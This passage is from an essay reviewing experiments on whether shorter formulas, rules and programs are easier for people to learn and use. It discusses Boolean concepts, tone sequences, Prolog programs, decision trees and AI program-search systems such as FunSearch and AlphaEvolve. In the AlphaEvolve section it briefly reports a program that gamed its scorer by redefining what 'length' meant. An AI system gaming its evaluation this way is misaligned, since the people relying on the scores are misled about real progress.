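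The effect of the labels also bears on an old argument against length, which is that people learn "dark and large" more easily than "dark or large" although the two formulas are equally long. Two features give four combinations, of which "and" picks out one and "or" picks out three. Both rules split the objects into one combination and the other three, with the labels swapped, so Feldman attributes the difference to a preference for small groups of members, which formula length doesn't explain.

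Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that a measure based on MDL also accounted well for how people learn regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. In all this work, participants saw examples and had to find the pattern themselves. The results are therefore about discovering and remembering a rule, which is a different task from reading a theory that is already written out.

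### Rival measures for the same concepts

Feldman shortened his formulas by methods such as factoring, which can miss the shortest one. His formula for type III has six mentions:

$$(\lnot a \land \lnot(b \land c)) \lor (a \land \lnot b \land c)$$

But $(\lnot a \land \lnot c) \lor (\lnot b \land c)$ picks out the same four objects with four literals. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) used a more systematic procedure and found that the shorter formulas no longer predict the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues observed. Nine of Feldman's 41 formula lengths were too high.

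This led psychologists to propose other measures. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) calculates, for each feature, the proportion of members that stay in the concept when that feature changes. In the type I concept "not dark", changing the size or shape of any member gives another member, while changing the colour never does, so the proportions for colour, size and shape are 0, 1 and 1. In type VI, every change to a member produces a non-member, so the proportions are 0, 0 and 0. Vigo treats the proportions as coordinates and takes their distance from zero, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for type I and 0 for type VI. The complexity is the number of members divided by one plus this distance, which gives $4/2.41 = 1.66$ for type I and $4/1 = 4$ for type VI.

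Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour their own theory, in which people represent a concept as a set of alternative possibilities, or mental models, and merge possibilities by dropping any feature that makes no difference given the others. "Not dark" needs one model, while the type VI concept needs four, one for each member. The table compares the measures for the six types.

| Type | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Vigo's complexity | Mental models |
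|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (easiest) | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 | 3 |
| VI (hardest) | 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 4 |

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that, on Feldman's larger set of data, the number of mental models explains 57% of the variation and Vigo's measure about 42%. Feldman had responded to the criticism with a new measure, which breaks a concept down into simpler regularities and counts those that involve more features as more complex. This measure explains about 50%. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird put it and the number of models into one analysis, each explained some variation that the other missed.

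All of these measures are close to the idea of compression. A feature that makes no difference shortens the formula, reduces the number of models and raises Vigo's proportions, so every measure rates type I as simplest and type VI as most complex. The amoeba data are good evidence that people learn a concept more easily if it has regularities they can use, but much weaker evidence that counting the symbols in the shortest formula is the right way to measure those regularities.

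### Memory for sequences of tones

The closest match between description length and difficulty comes from a memory experiment. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues played people sequences of two tones, A and B. They proposed that listeners store such a sequence as a short program in a small mental language. Its instructions are to stay on the same tone, change to the other one, or repeat something a given number of times, and repetitions can contain other repetitions.

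In this language, AABBAABBAABBAABB is "play a tone twice, then change; do this eight times", and ABABABABABABABAB is "play a tone once, then change; do this 16 times". The complexity of a sequence is a weighted count of the instructions and digits in its shortest program. Both of these sequences score 6, as does a sequence of eight As followed by eight Bs. An irregular sequence of the same length can score 23.

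In the first experiment, 28 people listened to ten sequences of 16 tones. They heard each sequence eight times, and then had to press a key whenever a tone was wrong. Planton and colleagues combined speed and errors into one score. The average score for each sequence had a correlation of 0.98 with the sequence's complexity, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. As the theory predicts, people did about equally well on all the sequences with a complexity of 6. On the most complex sequence, they noticed only 41% of the wrong tones.

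The relationship was weaker for shorter sequences. The correlation was 0.63 for 12 tones and about the same for 8, and with 6 tones complexity had no effect once the researchers excluded AAAAAA. Planton and colleagues think this is because people can hold about six tones in memory without compressing them. For short sequences, performance depended more on simple statistics, such as how often a B follows an A. The near-perfect correlation comes from only ten sequences, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range of complexity.

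Planton and colleagues compared their measure with several others, including an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity based on how often small, randomly chosen Turing machines print a given sequence. By that estimate, every 12-tone sequence is far more complex than any 6-tone sequence, but people did about as well on AAAAAABBBBBB as on ABAAAB. The Lempel–Ziv method, which cuts a string into segments that differ from all earlier ones, did even worse. It divides AABBAABBAABBAABB into A, AB, B, AA, BB, AAB, BA and ABB. This division doesn't capture the repetition of AABB, which a listener hears at once, so the method rates the sequence as one of the least compressible in the experiment.

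All of these measures compress a sequence, but they differ in which regularities they can use. The one that uses the same regularities as listeners predicted difficulty best.

### The choice of primitive operations

Every measure of this kind depends on its primitives, the basic operations that a description can use without defining them. Feldman calls the length of the shortest formula "an essentially universal measure", but it depends heavily on the restriction to "and", "or" and "not". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird ask why a formula shouldn't also use "or else", meaning one or the other but not both. With $\oplus$ for "or else", the type VI concept becomes

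$$\lnot(a \oplus b \oplus c)$$

This has three mentions, while type III still needs at least four, so the hardest concept would have a shorter formula than one that people find much easier. As theory predicts, changing the language can shift lengths by a constant, which is enough to reverse the order of formulas this short.

When people describe concepts in their own words, they use much more than "and", "or" and "not". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe experiments in which participants worked out how three switches controlled a light, and then explained the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were shortest formulas. One rule was that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off. Written with the three operations, this rule mentions each switch twice, for a total of six mentions, and every theory predicts that it is difficult. People found it easy, apparently because English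 has a phrase for things that are all the same.

One concern is that researchers can choose the primitives after seeing which patterns people find easy. If people do well on a pattern with a long description, a new primitive can shorten that description. Planton and colleagues revised their measure after seeing their results, although they added a restriction instead of a primitive. The shortest program for ABBAAB treats it as AB, BA, AB, but people found sequences like this harder than predicted. Participants seemed to hear A, BB, AA, B, so the revised measure excludes any program that splits a run of identical tones. The revised measure fitted the data better than the original, which is expected because the same data had suggested the change. The revision also implies that people don't always find the shortest description, even in a language designed to match their own.

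Planton and colleagues answer part of the worry well. They had developed the language earlier, for a study in which people remembered positions on an octagon, and reduced it to the few operations that make sense for two tones. In the experiments with sequences of 6 and 8 tones, they used every suitable sequence, so they couldn't have picked only the ones that suited their theory. They acknowledge that the choice of primitives and weights is partly arbitrary, and that another set of long sequences might favour another measure.

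Researchers can also estimate the primitives from data. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* describes large experiments that do this by comparing people's learning curves with those predicted by different sets of primitives. The results favoured a rich set of logical operations over a minimal one. They also favoured including quantifiers such as "all" and "some" that range over objects, but not ones that range over properties. Estimating the primitives makes the theory testable, because primitives estimated from one group of concepts can predict how hard people will find others. It also means that researchers have to discover the relevant language by studying people. A system that measures length in Python or in the notation of set theory would be using a different language.

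The link might also fail for larger patterns. Feldman's concepts contain at most four objects or leave out at most four, and the longest tone sequences last less than four seconds. A person can apply even the ten-mention formula to an amoeba in a few steps, so these experiments don't test short descriptions that take many steps to run, like the rules of Go. About half of the shortest programs for the tone sequences had only two levels of repetition, and Planton and colleagues note that deeper nesting may take mental effort that their measure leaves out.

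### Simplicity as a principle of cognition

Some psychologists think results like these reflect something very general about the mind. Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of observations, and Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, propose that the mind chooses the one that gives the shortest code for the data. They trace the idea to the physicist Ernst Mach. For example, a wavy curve can look straight from one particular angle, but people who see a straight line don't suspect it is a wavy curve. That interpretation would take longer to describe, because it would have to specify both the curve and the exact angle.

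Chater and Vitányi cite evidence from vision, language, memory and similarity judgements, including Feldman's experiment. They also explain why the proposal is hard to test. Its predictions depend on how the mind represents the data, which psychologists don't agree on, and people may prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it. With these two problems, defenders can explain away many failed predictions. The evidence from the brain is mixed, since early vision seems to compress its input but the brain also uses some highly redundant codes.

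The proposal is mainly about which pattern people choose, and studies of explanations test this more directly. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two other diseases could each explain one. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

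Participants might just have been reasoning about probability. If each disease affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, one alien in 15 would have the first disease, but only one in 225 would have both of the others by chance. Lombrozo therefore ran further experiments in which participants learned how common the diseases were. They still needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred two causes to one, although they did choose two when the probabilities unambiguously favored it. Participants who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

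The number of causes in an explanation only roughly predicts whether people will prefer it. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo compared this number with the number of causes the explanation leaves unexplained. Across four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. Suppose one doctor blames a patient's symptoms on two unrelated conditions, and another names the same two conditions and adds an infection that caused both. The second explanation is longer, but it is simpler by this measure because it has one unexplained cause instead of two. The preference for simpler explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two separate effects, and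 modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect. With a third arrangement of causes, people preferred the more complex explanation.

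## Experiments on reading learned rules, formulas and code

Researchers have studied how well people can use a written theory by giving them logic programs, sets of rules, decision trees or arithmetic formulas and asking what each would output for a new case. Some of these studies vary the length of the text, while others vary the names in it, its layout, or the number of steps a reader has to carry out.

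### Helper concepts and meaningful names

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether a shorter version of the same program is easier to understand. In 2016 they gave four programs about family relations, each defining a relation called *p*, to 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All the students had passed a course in the programming language Prolog. They also had a family tree of 17 people and answered seven questions per program. For five questions they had to decide whether *p* held between two given people, and for the other two they had to find people for whom it held.

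Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw the symbols *q1* and *q2*, with two-letter codes for the people. Each student got two programs with the helper *p1*, which means parent, and two without it. Under the definition of comprehensibility, people must answer without looking at the program again, but in this experiment the program reappeared on the page with the first question. The scores therefore probably depend less on memory than they would under the definition.

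In general, the helper made no reliable difference. Any benefit of shortness should be largest for the great-grandparent program, which the helper shrinks from 96 symbols to 24. The helper did seem to help with this program, but only among students who saw the meaningless symbols and had not been asked to name the relation before the questions. With the helper, these students got about 1.6 more of the seven questions right. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time.

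Students understood the programs better with the familiar names "father" and "mother" than with *q1* and *q2*, although both versions have the same number of symbols. This fits the idea of conditional complexity, since a reader who recognises "parent of a parent" has almost nothing left to learn. Muggleton and colleagues don't give the average scores for the two versions, so it is unclear how much the names helped.

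The differences between the four programs also count against length as a measure of difficulty:

| Program | Symbols with helper | Symbols without helper | Average score out of 7 | Students who named the relation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 21 | 18 | 5.7 | 36% |
| Grandparent | 21 | 36 | 5.9 | 64% |
| Great-grandparent | 24 | 96 | 6.2 | 69% |
| Ancestor | 27 | 30 | 4.2 | 41% |

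The averages cover both versions of each program. Students scored highest on great-grandparent, which is by far the longest program without the helper, and lowest on ancestor, which is short in both versions. The ancestor program refers to itself, so a reader has to reapply the same rule for each generation. But all students saw the programs in the order of the table, so practice may have raised the great-grandparent score and tiredness may have lowered the ancestor score.

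Students who could name a relation correctly also answered more questions about it. For ancestor they averaged 5.8, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students in London, some wrote names next to the program before answering, apparently because it made the questions easier. But telling students to think of a name first did not raise their scores. Recognising the relation may help people answer, or people who can work out the answers may find it easier to recognise.

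Higher scores were also associated with shorter times (correlation −0.38), so a reader who takes a long time over a program has often not understood it.

### Rules that people could use but not find

The second trial compared reading a rule with discovering it. Muggleton and colleagues invented a chemistry problem with the same structure as the grandparent relation. A learning program called Metagol found the rules from a few examples, and the researchers then asked 22 students to find them from the same examples. Thirteen students tried to write the rules down, and only one succeeded.

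The other 21 students in this group averaged 1.8 out of 7 when they answered questions from the examples alone, and 5.2 after they read Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2.

This is good evidence that a rule can be hard to find but fairly easy to apply. It also limits what we can infer about written theories from the experiments on concept learning, because people who struggle to learn a concept from examples may find it much easier once someone states it. Still, the students got between a quarter and 40% of the questions wrong, even though they had studied Prolog and logic and had only four rules to read.

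### Running a model by hand

A decision tree's length is the same for every input, but some inputs take more work to follow through the tree than others. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) describe a tree in which one input reaches an answer after five branches and another after ten. A computer needs 17 basic operations for the first input and 32 for the second. Each branch takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and comparing), and there are two more at the end. Measures of a program's text are the same for both inputs, and so is cyclomatic complexity, a software engineering measure that counts the independent paths through a program.

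Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations predicts difficulty for people. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. They calculated each model's output for one input, then said what it would be after a small change to that input.

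Logistic regression is a formula. Participants multiplied each input by a given weight, added up the results and a constant to get a total $t$, and calculated

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.7^{-t}}$$

They answered yes if the result was at least 0.5, and no otherwise. The worksheet for the neural network had several such calculations, each feeding into the next.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
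|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the neural network.

People took longer when a model required more operations, both on the first input and after the change, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. But accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees, perhaps because the operation counts of the other two models varied less. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that requires more than about 100 operations. They note that only the neural networks required that many, so something else about neural networks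 might be the cause.

The study tested whether people could carry out instructions and anticipate a small change, which requires little insight into the model. For example, the last step of the logistic regression is unnecessary, because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when $t$ is at least 0, but a participant could get full marks without noticing this. Someone who did notice could have used a shorter formula with the same answers, so in this case a shorter description would also have been quicker to use.

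### Two programs for the same game

A theory that saves its reader work may need extra concepts, which make it harder to learn. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) studied this trade-off in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using two machine-learned programs for noughts and crosses.

One program uses only a rule for making legal moves and a test for a finished win. It counts a position as won in two moves if the player can make a move that gives the opponent no immediate win and leaves the player an immediate win after every reply. A reader has to search to apply this rule. With two marks each on the board, there are five possible moves, four replies to each and three moves after that, which makes 60 sequences. For a win in three moves, starting with one mark each, there are up to $7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 2{,}520$ sequences.

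The other program also has the concept of a pair, which is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. By its rule, a position is won in two moves if the player can make exactly two pairs and leave the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. The reader only needs to count the pairs after each of five possible moves. For a win in three, the player first makes one pair, which forces the opponent to block it, and then makes two. The reader then has at most $7 \times 5 = 35$ sequences to check.

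Ai and colleagues proposed two conditions for an explanation to help people, which they call a cognitive window and relate to Michie's human window. One concerns how hard the theory is to learn. They assume that people learn a theory by searching through all the theories of its size, and that this becomes harmful when there are too many. If a theory has $n$ rules, each of which follows one of $m$ templates and has at most $j$ conditions, and there are $p$ concepts to choose from, the number of possible theories is

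$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

For the program with pairs, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so there are 32 possibilities for each rule. Picking one of 32 takes 5 bits, so this condition amounts to a limit on description length in a language with these templates and concepts built in. A theory with two rules takes 10 bits, one with four takes 20, and the full explanation of a win in three moves, with seven rules, takes 35.

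The other condition concerns how much a reader has to keep track of while working through a program. Ai and colleagues measure this by adding up the size of every item. A board counts as 10, for example, and making one legal move on it can count as 34. They predict that an explanation won't help if its total is as high as that of the program that uses only the basic rules.

Many people already play noughts and crosses well, and three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect of explanations. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game. In their Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the board looks different.

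They recruited 90 people online and analysed results from 58 whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low. All of them practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program with pairs. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions, without explanations to refer to.

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. Here the concept of a pair saves no work.
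- For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better than those without.
- For wins in three moves, people with explanations did worse than those without. Ai and colleagues think that they had learned only part of the explanation and applied that.

The explanation for wins in three moves took much less work to run than a search, so the work of running it can't account for the harm, but its length might. This makes the trial some of the best evidence that longer explanations are harder to use when people have to remember them.

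There are reasons for caution about these results. Ai and colleagues based their limits of two rules for online participants and four for students on how much of the strategy people could describe after training, rather than fixing them in advance. Positions that take three moves to win are also the hardest, and only one explanation was over the limit. In a parallel trial with students, only nine were left for the analysis of scores, too few to show anything. Ai and colleagues also didn't teach anyone the search-based program, so their comparison of the work needed to run each program rests on calculation alone.

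A different group of online participants had to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. Those who had seen explanations gave 37 descriptions for wins in two moves, of which only 2 were good, and nobody described a win in three moves well. Even when an explanation improves people's choices, most people may be unable to describe the strategy to someone else.

### The order of the parts

Which part of a theory people read first can affect how well they understand it, but doesn't change its description length. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort fruit by weight, using a balance that compares two pieces at a time. Merge sort, an efficient sorting method, arranges small groups and then merges them into larger ones. Half of the participants practised merging two sorted rows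 before sorting, and the other half practised sorting first. Some participants in each half also saw explanations of merging based on a program that a computer had learned.

The analysis covered 79 of the 124 people recruited online, all with scores near the average on a reasoning test. Those who had practised merging first were significantly better at sorting in the final test. The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had expected no benefit for merging, because the learned program contained no shortcut that would make it take less effort to carry out.

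The order of practice may not fully explain the difference. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who practised sorting first learned merging before the test and may have forgotten some of what they knew about sorting. The comparisons people made between fruits also show little use of merge sort. In the group that practised merging first without explanations, the share of sorting attempts that most resembled merge sort rose from 2.5% in practice to 10% in the test. In the group that also had explanations, it rose only from 0 to 2.5%, while the share that most resembled quick sort, another efficient method, rose more.

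### More lines and more concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied length more directly. They wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether the alien was satisfied.

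Lage and colleagues ran six experiments with 150 online participants each. Most people failed the practice questions, which left 367 in the analysis. The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of items each rule recommended (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often each condition appeared.

Each extra rule added only about one second to the response time, so people took eight or nine seconds longer with ten rules than with two. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine), and the paper's text and detailed results disagree about which. One second is long enough to see that a rule doesn't apply but hardly long enough to work through it, so people were probably able to skip most of the added rules.

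A new concept added about six seconds to response times, as much as five or six extra rules did. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. The kind of question often mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would make a difference than to make a recommendation themselves, and they made more mistakes.

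Lage and colleagues also tested whether naming a concept helps. They compared rules that defined a combination of conditions once and then referred to it by name with rules that wrote the combination out wherever it applied. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster without the names, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time.

Shortening a text can make it slower to use. Suppose a rule set uses the same five-word combination twice. Written out both times, it takes ten words. Giving it a one-word name reduces the total to eight, with six for the definition and two for the references. A preference for short descriptions would favour the named version, but the reader then has to find the definition and carry its result back to the rule.

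The result seems to conflict with Shapiro's experience with chess rules, where named parts made the rules much easier to read. A name may help only when it appears often or readers already know what it means. In Lage and colleagues' rules, each named concept appeared only twice outside its definition, and people had to work out every one to answer the question. In the great-grandparent program, the helper "parent" replaces 24 mentions of fathers and mothers, and every reader already knows what a parent is. Shapiro's experts also knew what their names meant, since they had chosen the parts themselves.

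None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. By contrast, Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) in which people predicted a house-price model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer. In the Island Game, too, the longest explanation led to worse moves. The results may differ partly because the tasks did. The rules about aliens stayed on the screen, and participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they could take more time over longer rules. Island Game players had to choose moves from memory. Lage and colleagues had also excluded everyone who found the basic task too difficult.

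### Tables, trees and lists

The same rules can be written in several forms, which can require different amounts of reading. A decision table has an entry for each combination of conditions. In a decision list, the reader goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. In a decision set, each rule can be read independently of the others.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Muggleton and colleagues, compared decision sets with decision lists. People answered multiple-choice questions faster and more accurately with sets. When they had to describe in their own words which cases fell into a category, they were three times as accurate with sets, and their descriptions were shorter and took less time.

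The likely reason is that a rule in a list depends on the rules above it. Consider the list "if it is raining, take an umbrella; otherwise, if it is cold, take a coat; otherwise, take a hat." The last rule looks short, but it applies only when it is neither raining nor cold. In a set, that rule has to state both conditions, which makes it longer but lets people read it alone. Simon saw the same advantage in nearly decomposable systems.

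Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared tables, trees and rules for credit decisions. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most said tables were easier to use. But Lage and colleagues cite work by Subramanian and colleagues (1992) in which people working with games preferred trees to tables. The best format probably depends on the task. A table suits someone who has all the facts of a case and needs to find the matching entry, whereas a tree suits someone who learns the facts one by one. The best format may also depend on size, because each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of combinations in a table.

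In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), people ranked trees as more understandable than rules. The more complex models seemed less understandable in one of the two cases tested. Lage and colleagues cite this study as evidence that larger models can sometimes be easier to understand. But participants only judged how understandable the models seemed, and didn't have to use them to answer questions.

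### Which rules people find convincing

People's ratings sometimes agree with their performance. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people rated rule sets with more rules or more new concepts as harder to use, which roughly matched their response times. But the participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may have preferred whatever took less time.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility, measured by the mistakes people make in applying a model, from plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. Its example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but which nobody who knows about the weather would believe.

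Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online participants pairs of computer-generated rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Participants chose which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers picked subjects that people could understand but knew too little about to judge reliably whether a rule was correct, and told participants that they didn't need to check. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements.

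People didn't prefer shorter rules in any of the four subject areas, and in two they had a weak preference for longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. An extra condition can make a rule sound better supported even when it doesn't make the rule more accurate.

This can be reconciled with Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. The students in her study compared causes of the same symptoms, where a second disease is one more thing that has to have happened. An extra condition in a rule can instead look like one more piece of evidence.

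A rule's content may matter more than either effect. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe earlier work by Paulheim in which people gave high ratings to a rule that cities with many events have a high quality of life, and low ratings to one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The second rule is longer, but its main problem is that its conditions seem to have little to do with quality of life.

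Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of computer systems that advise doctors. In that study, overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too heavily. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A developer who adjusted a system's explanations to please its users could therefore make them more willing to accept its theories without helping them understand those theories better.

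## Research systems that use shortness as a stand-in for comprehensibility

A system that searches for programs or theories may have to compare a million candidates, too many for people to read. Researchers who want readable output therefore tend to score something a computer can count, such as characters, symbols or steps, and expect shorter candidates to be easier to understand. Bengio and co-authors expect the same of their Scientist AI. Several systems already work this way, and there is evidence about what people could do with the output of some of them.

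### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. The language model writes a new program from two earlier ones, and the scorer runs it. FunSearch stores every program that works, builds later prompts from the best ones, and generates about a million samples in total.

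FunSearch uses length only when it picks programs for a prompt. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, prefers groups with high scores, and within a group prefers programs with fewer characters. Since it compares length only among programs with the same scores, a shorter program can't make up for a worse score, unlike in MDL, where a shorter model can make up for a worse fit.

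The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line. The points lie in a grid with $n$ coordinates, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2 and wraps around. FunSearch wrote a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed procedure adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. For eight coordinates, four of 140 runs produced a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The researchers derived an explicit construction of the set by reading the function and simplifying it by hand.

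Reading the programs helped even more with a related problem, admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets. The researchers noticed that one program for vectors with 12 coordinates treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed that the resulting set stays the same if you rotate the coordinates within any group, and then had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. This shrank the search space enough for them to go up to 24 coordinates. FunSearch had already raised the lower bound on a constant that describes how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202.

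This is better evidence of comprehension than a rating would be, since the readers found something in the code and used it. But they were experts who had built the system, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim in general only that the programs are easier to understand than "a list of numbers". That is a weak claim, because the set with 24 coordinates contains 237,984 vectors and its program takes a few lines.

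It is also unclear how much of the readability comes from shortness. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that language models learn from code written by people and tend to write similar code. To separate this effect from that of shortness, someone could run the system with and without the preference for short programs and give the results to outside readers. The researchers also added the comments themselves in a published program that packs items into bins, which made the text longer.

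### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve files with hundreds of lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They suggest that searching among programs may favour simple and elegant solutions, but they mostly used AlphaEvolve in a way that sacrifices the programs' readability.

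In this "search mode", each program is a search procedure that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and it is scored on the quality of what it finds. Georgiev and colleagues write that these programs "can not easily be interpreted", although people can still study the constructions. In "generalizer mode", a program has to solve the problem for any size $n$ and is scored on how well it does across many sizes. This doesn't reward short text directly, but a program can't score well by storing an answer for one size. When the researchers wanted interpretable programs, they also showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small $n$, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

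Getting from such a program to an idea can take a lot of work. One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was finding small Nikodym sets. In a space where each coordinate takes $q$ values, a Nikodym set contains, for every point, a whole line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. To make the set small, you delete as many points as you can. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve deleted the eight surfaces $(x, y, x^i y)$ for $i$ from −4 to 4 except 0, which seemed to remove about $8q^2$ points.

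In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, Tao (2025) reports that another AI system, Deep Think, then replaced the 4 with an adjustable number and argued loosely that one could delete about $2q^2 \log q$ points. People who inspected the argument saw that it didn't need the particular surfaces, because deleting that many points at random also works and is much easier to prove.

They then went back to deleting surfaces. Each surface removes about $q^2$ points, and a line survives only if it misses every deleted surface. A line misses a surface of high degree with probability about $1/e$, or 37%, but misses a quadratic surface with probability 1/2. You should therefore be able to delete about 1.44 times as many quadratic surfaces, for a total of $2.89q^2 \log q$ points. A geometric obstacle prevented a proof of this, but with further changes that no AI had suggested, Tao proved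 a figure of about $2.44q^2 \log q$ for odd $q$.

AlphaEvolve's output helped, but Tao wrote the final proofs himself. He kept the program's idea of deleting surfaces and discarded nearly all of its details. The version that people understood was also better than the original.

In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues studied permutations that AlphaEvolve suggested, which did well for the sizes it was tested on, and proved that the pattern works in general. When the size is a power of 2, they could also describe the resulting structure exactly, using a simple property of digits already used in Monte Carlo integration and mathematical finance. As conditional complexity would suggest, the pattern was easy to describe for people who already had the right concept.

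When programs are longer, people may stop reading the code. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged progress by looking at the constructions, pictures of them, and charts of the scores. Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to look at more closely.

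Scores could be misleading. One program got a high score by defining a new kind of list and changing what "length" meant for it. A mathematician said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". People can catch such tricks by looking at the construction, without following the code. The study comes from Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve. It relies on interviews and usage logs, so it shows how people worked with the system but not how well they understood its programs.

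Researchers can also select for short programs after the search. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. To compare the players, the researchers studied the simplest program that fitted the data well instead of the one that fitted best. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a software engineering metric based on a program's operators and operands. Predictive fit shows that the programs match behaviour. The researchers also call the programs interpretable because they are human-readable Python functions and use concepts from psychology and game theory.

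### Proofs that a machine has checked

AlphaEvolve also found small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, Deep Think proved an exact formula for the size of one construction. For a prime $p$ that is one more than a multiple of 4, the size is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean so that a computer could check every step. The proof was a long but fairly elementary counting argument.

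In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, which needed every ingredient to be in mathlib. Deep Think gave only an approximate formula, so Georgiev and colleagues couldn't compare it with sizes they had computed. They had to read the proof themselves. The proof contained an unexpected link to elliptic curves, which explains why the error in the formula grows like $p^{3/2}$ instead of following a simple polynomial.

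In this case, the proof without a machine check gave people more insight than the one with it. That probably has more to do with the mathematics than with the checking, but it shows that a proof can be insightful or machine-checked without being both. Mathematicians had learned very little from the 166-page proof about fluid flow, and a Lean check would have made them more certain of the result without adding to what they learned.

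### One formula, two lengths

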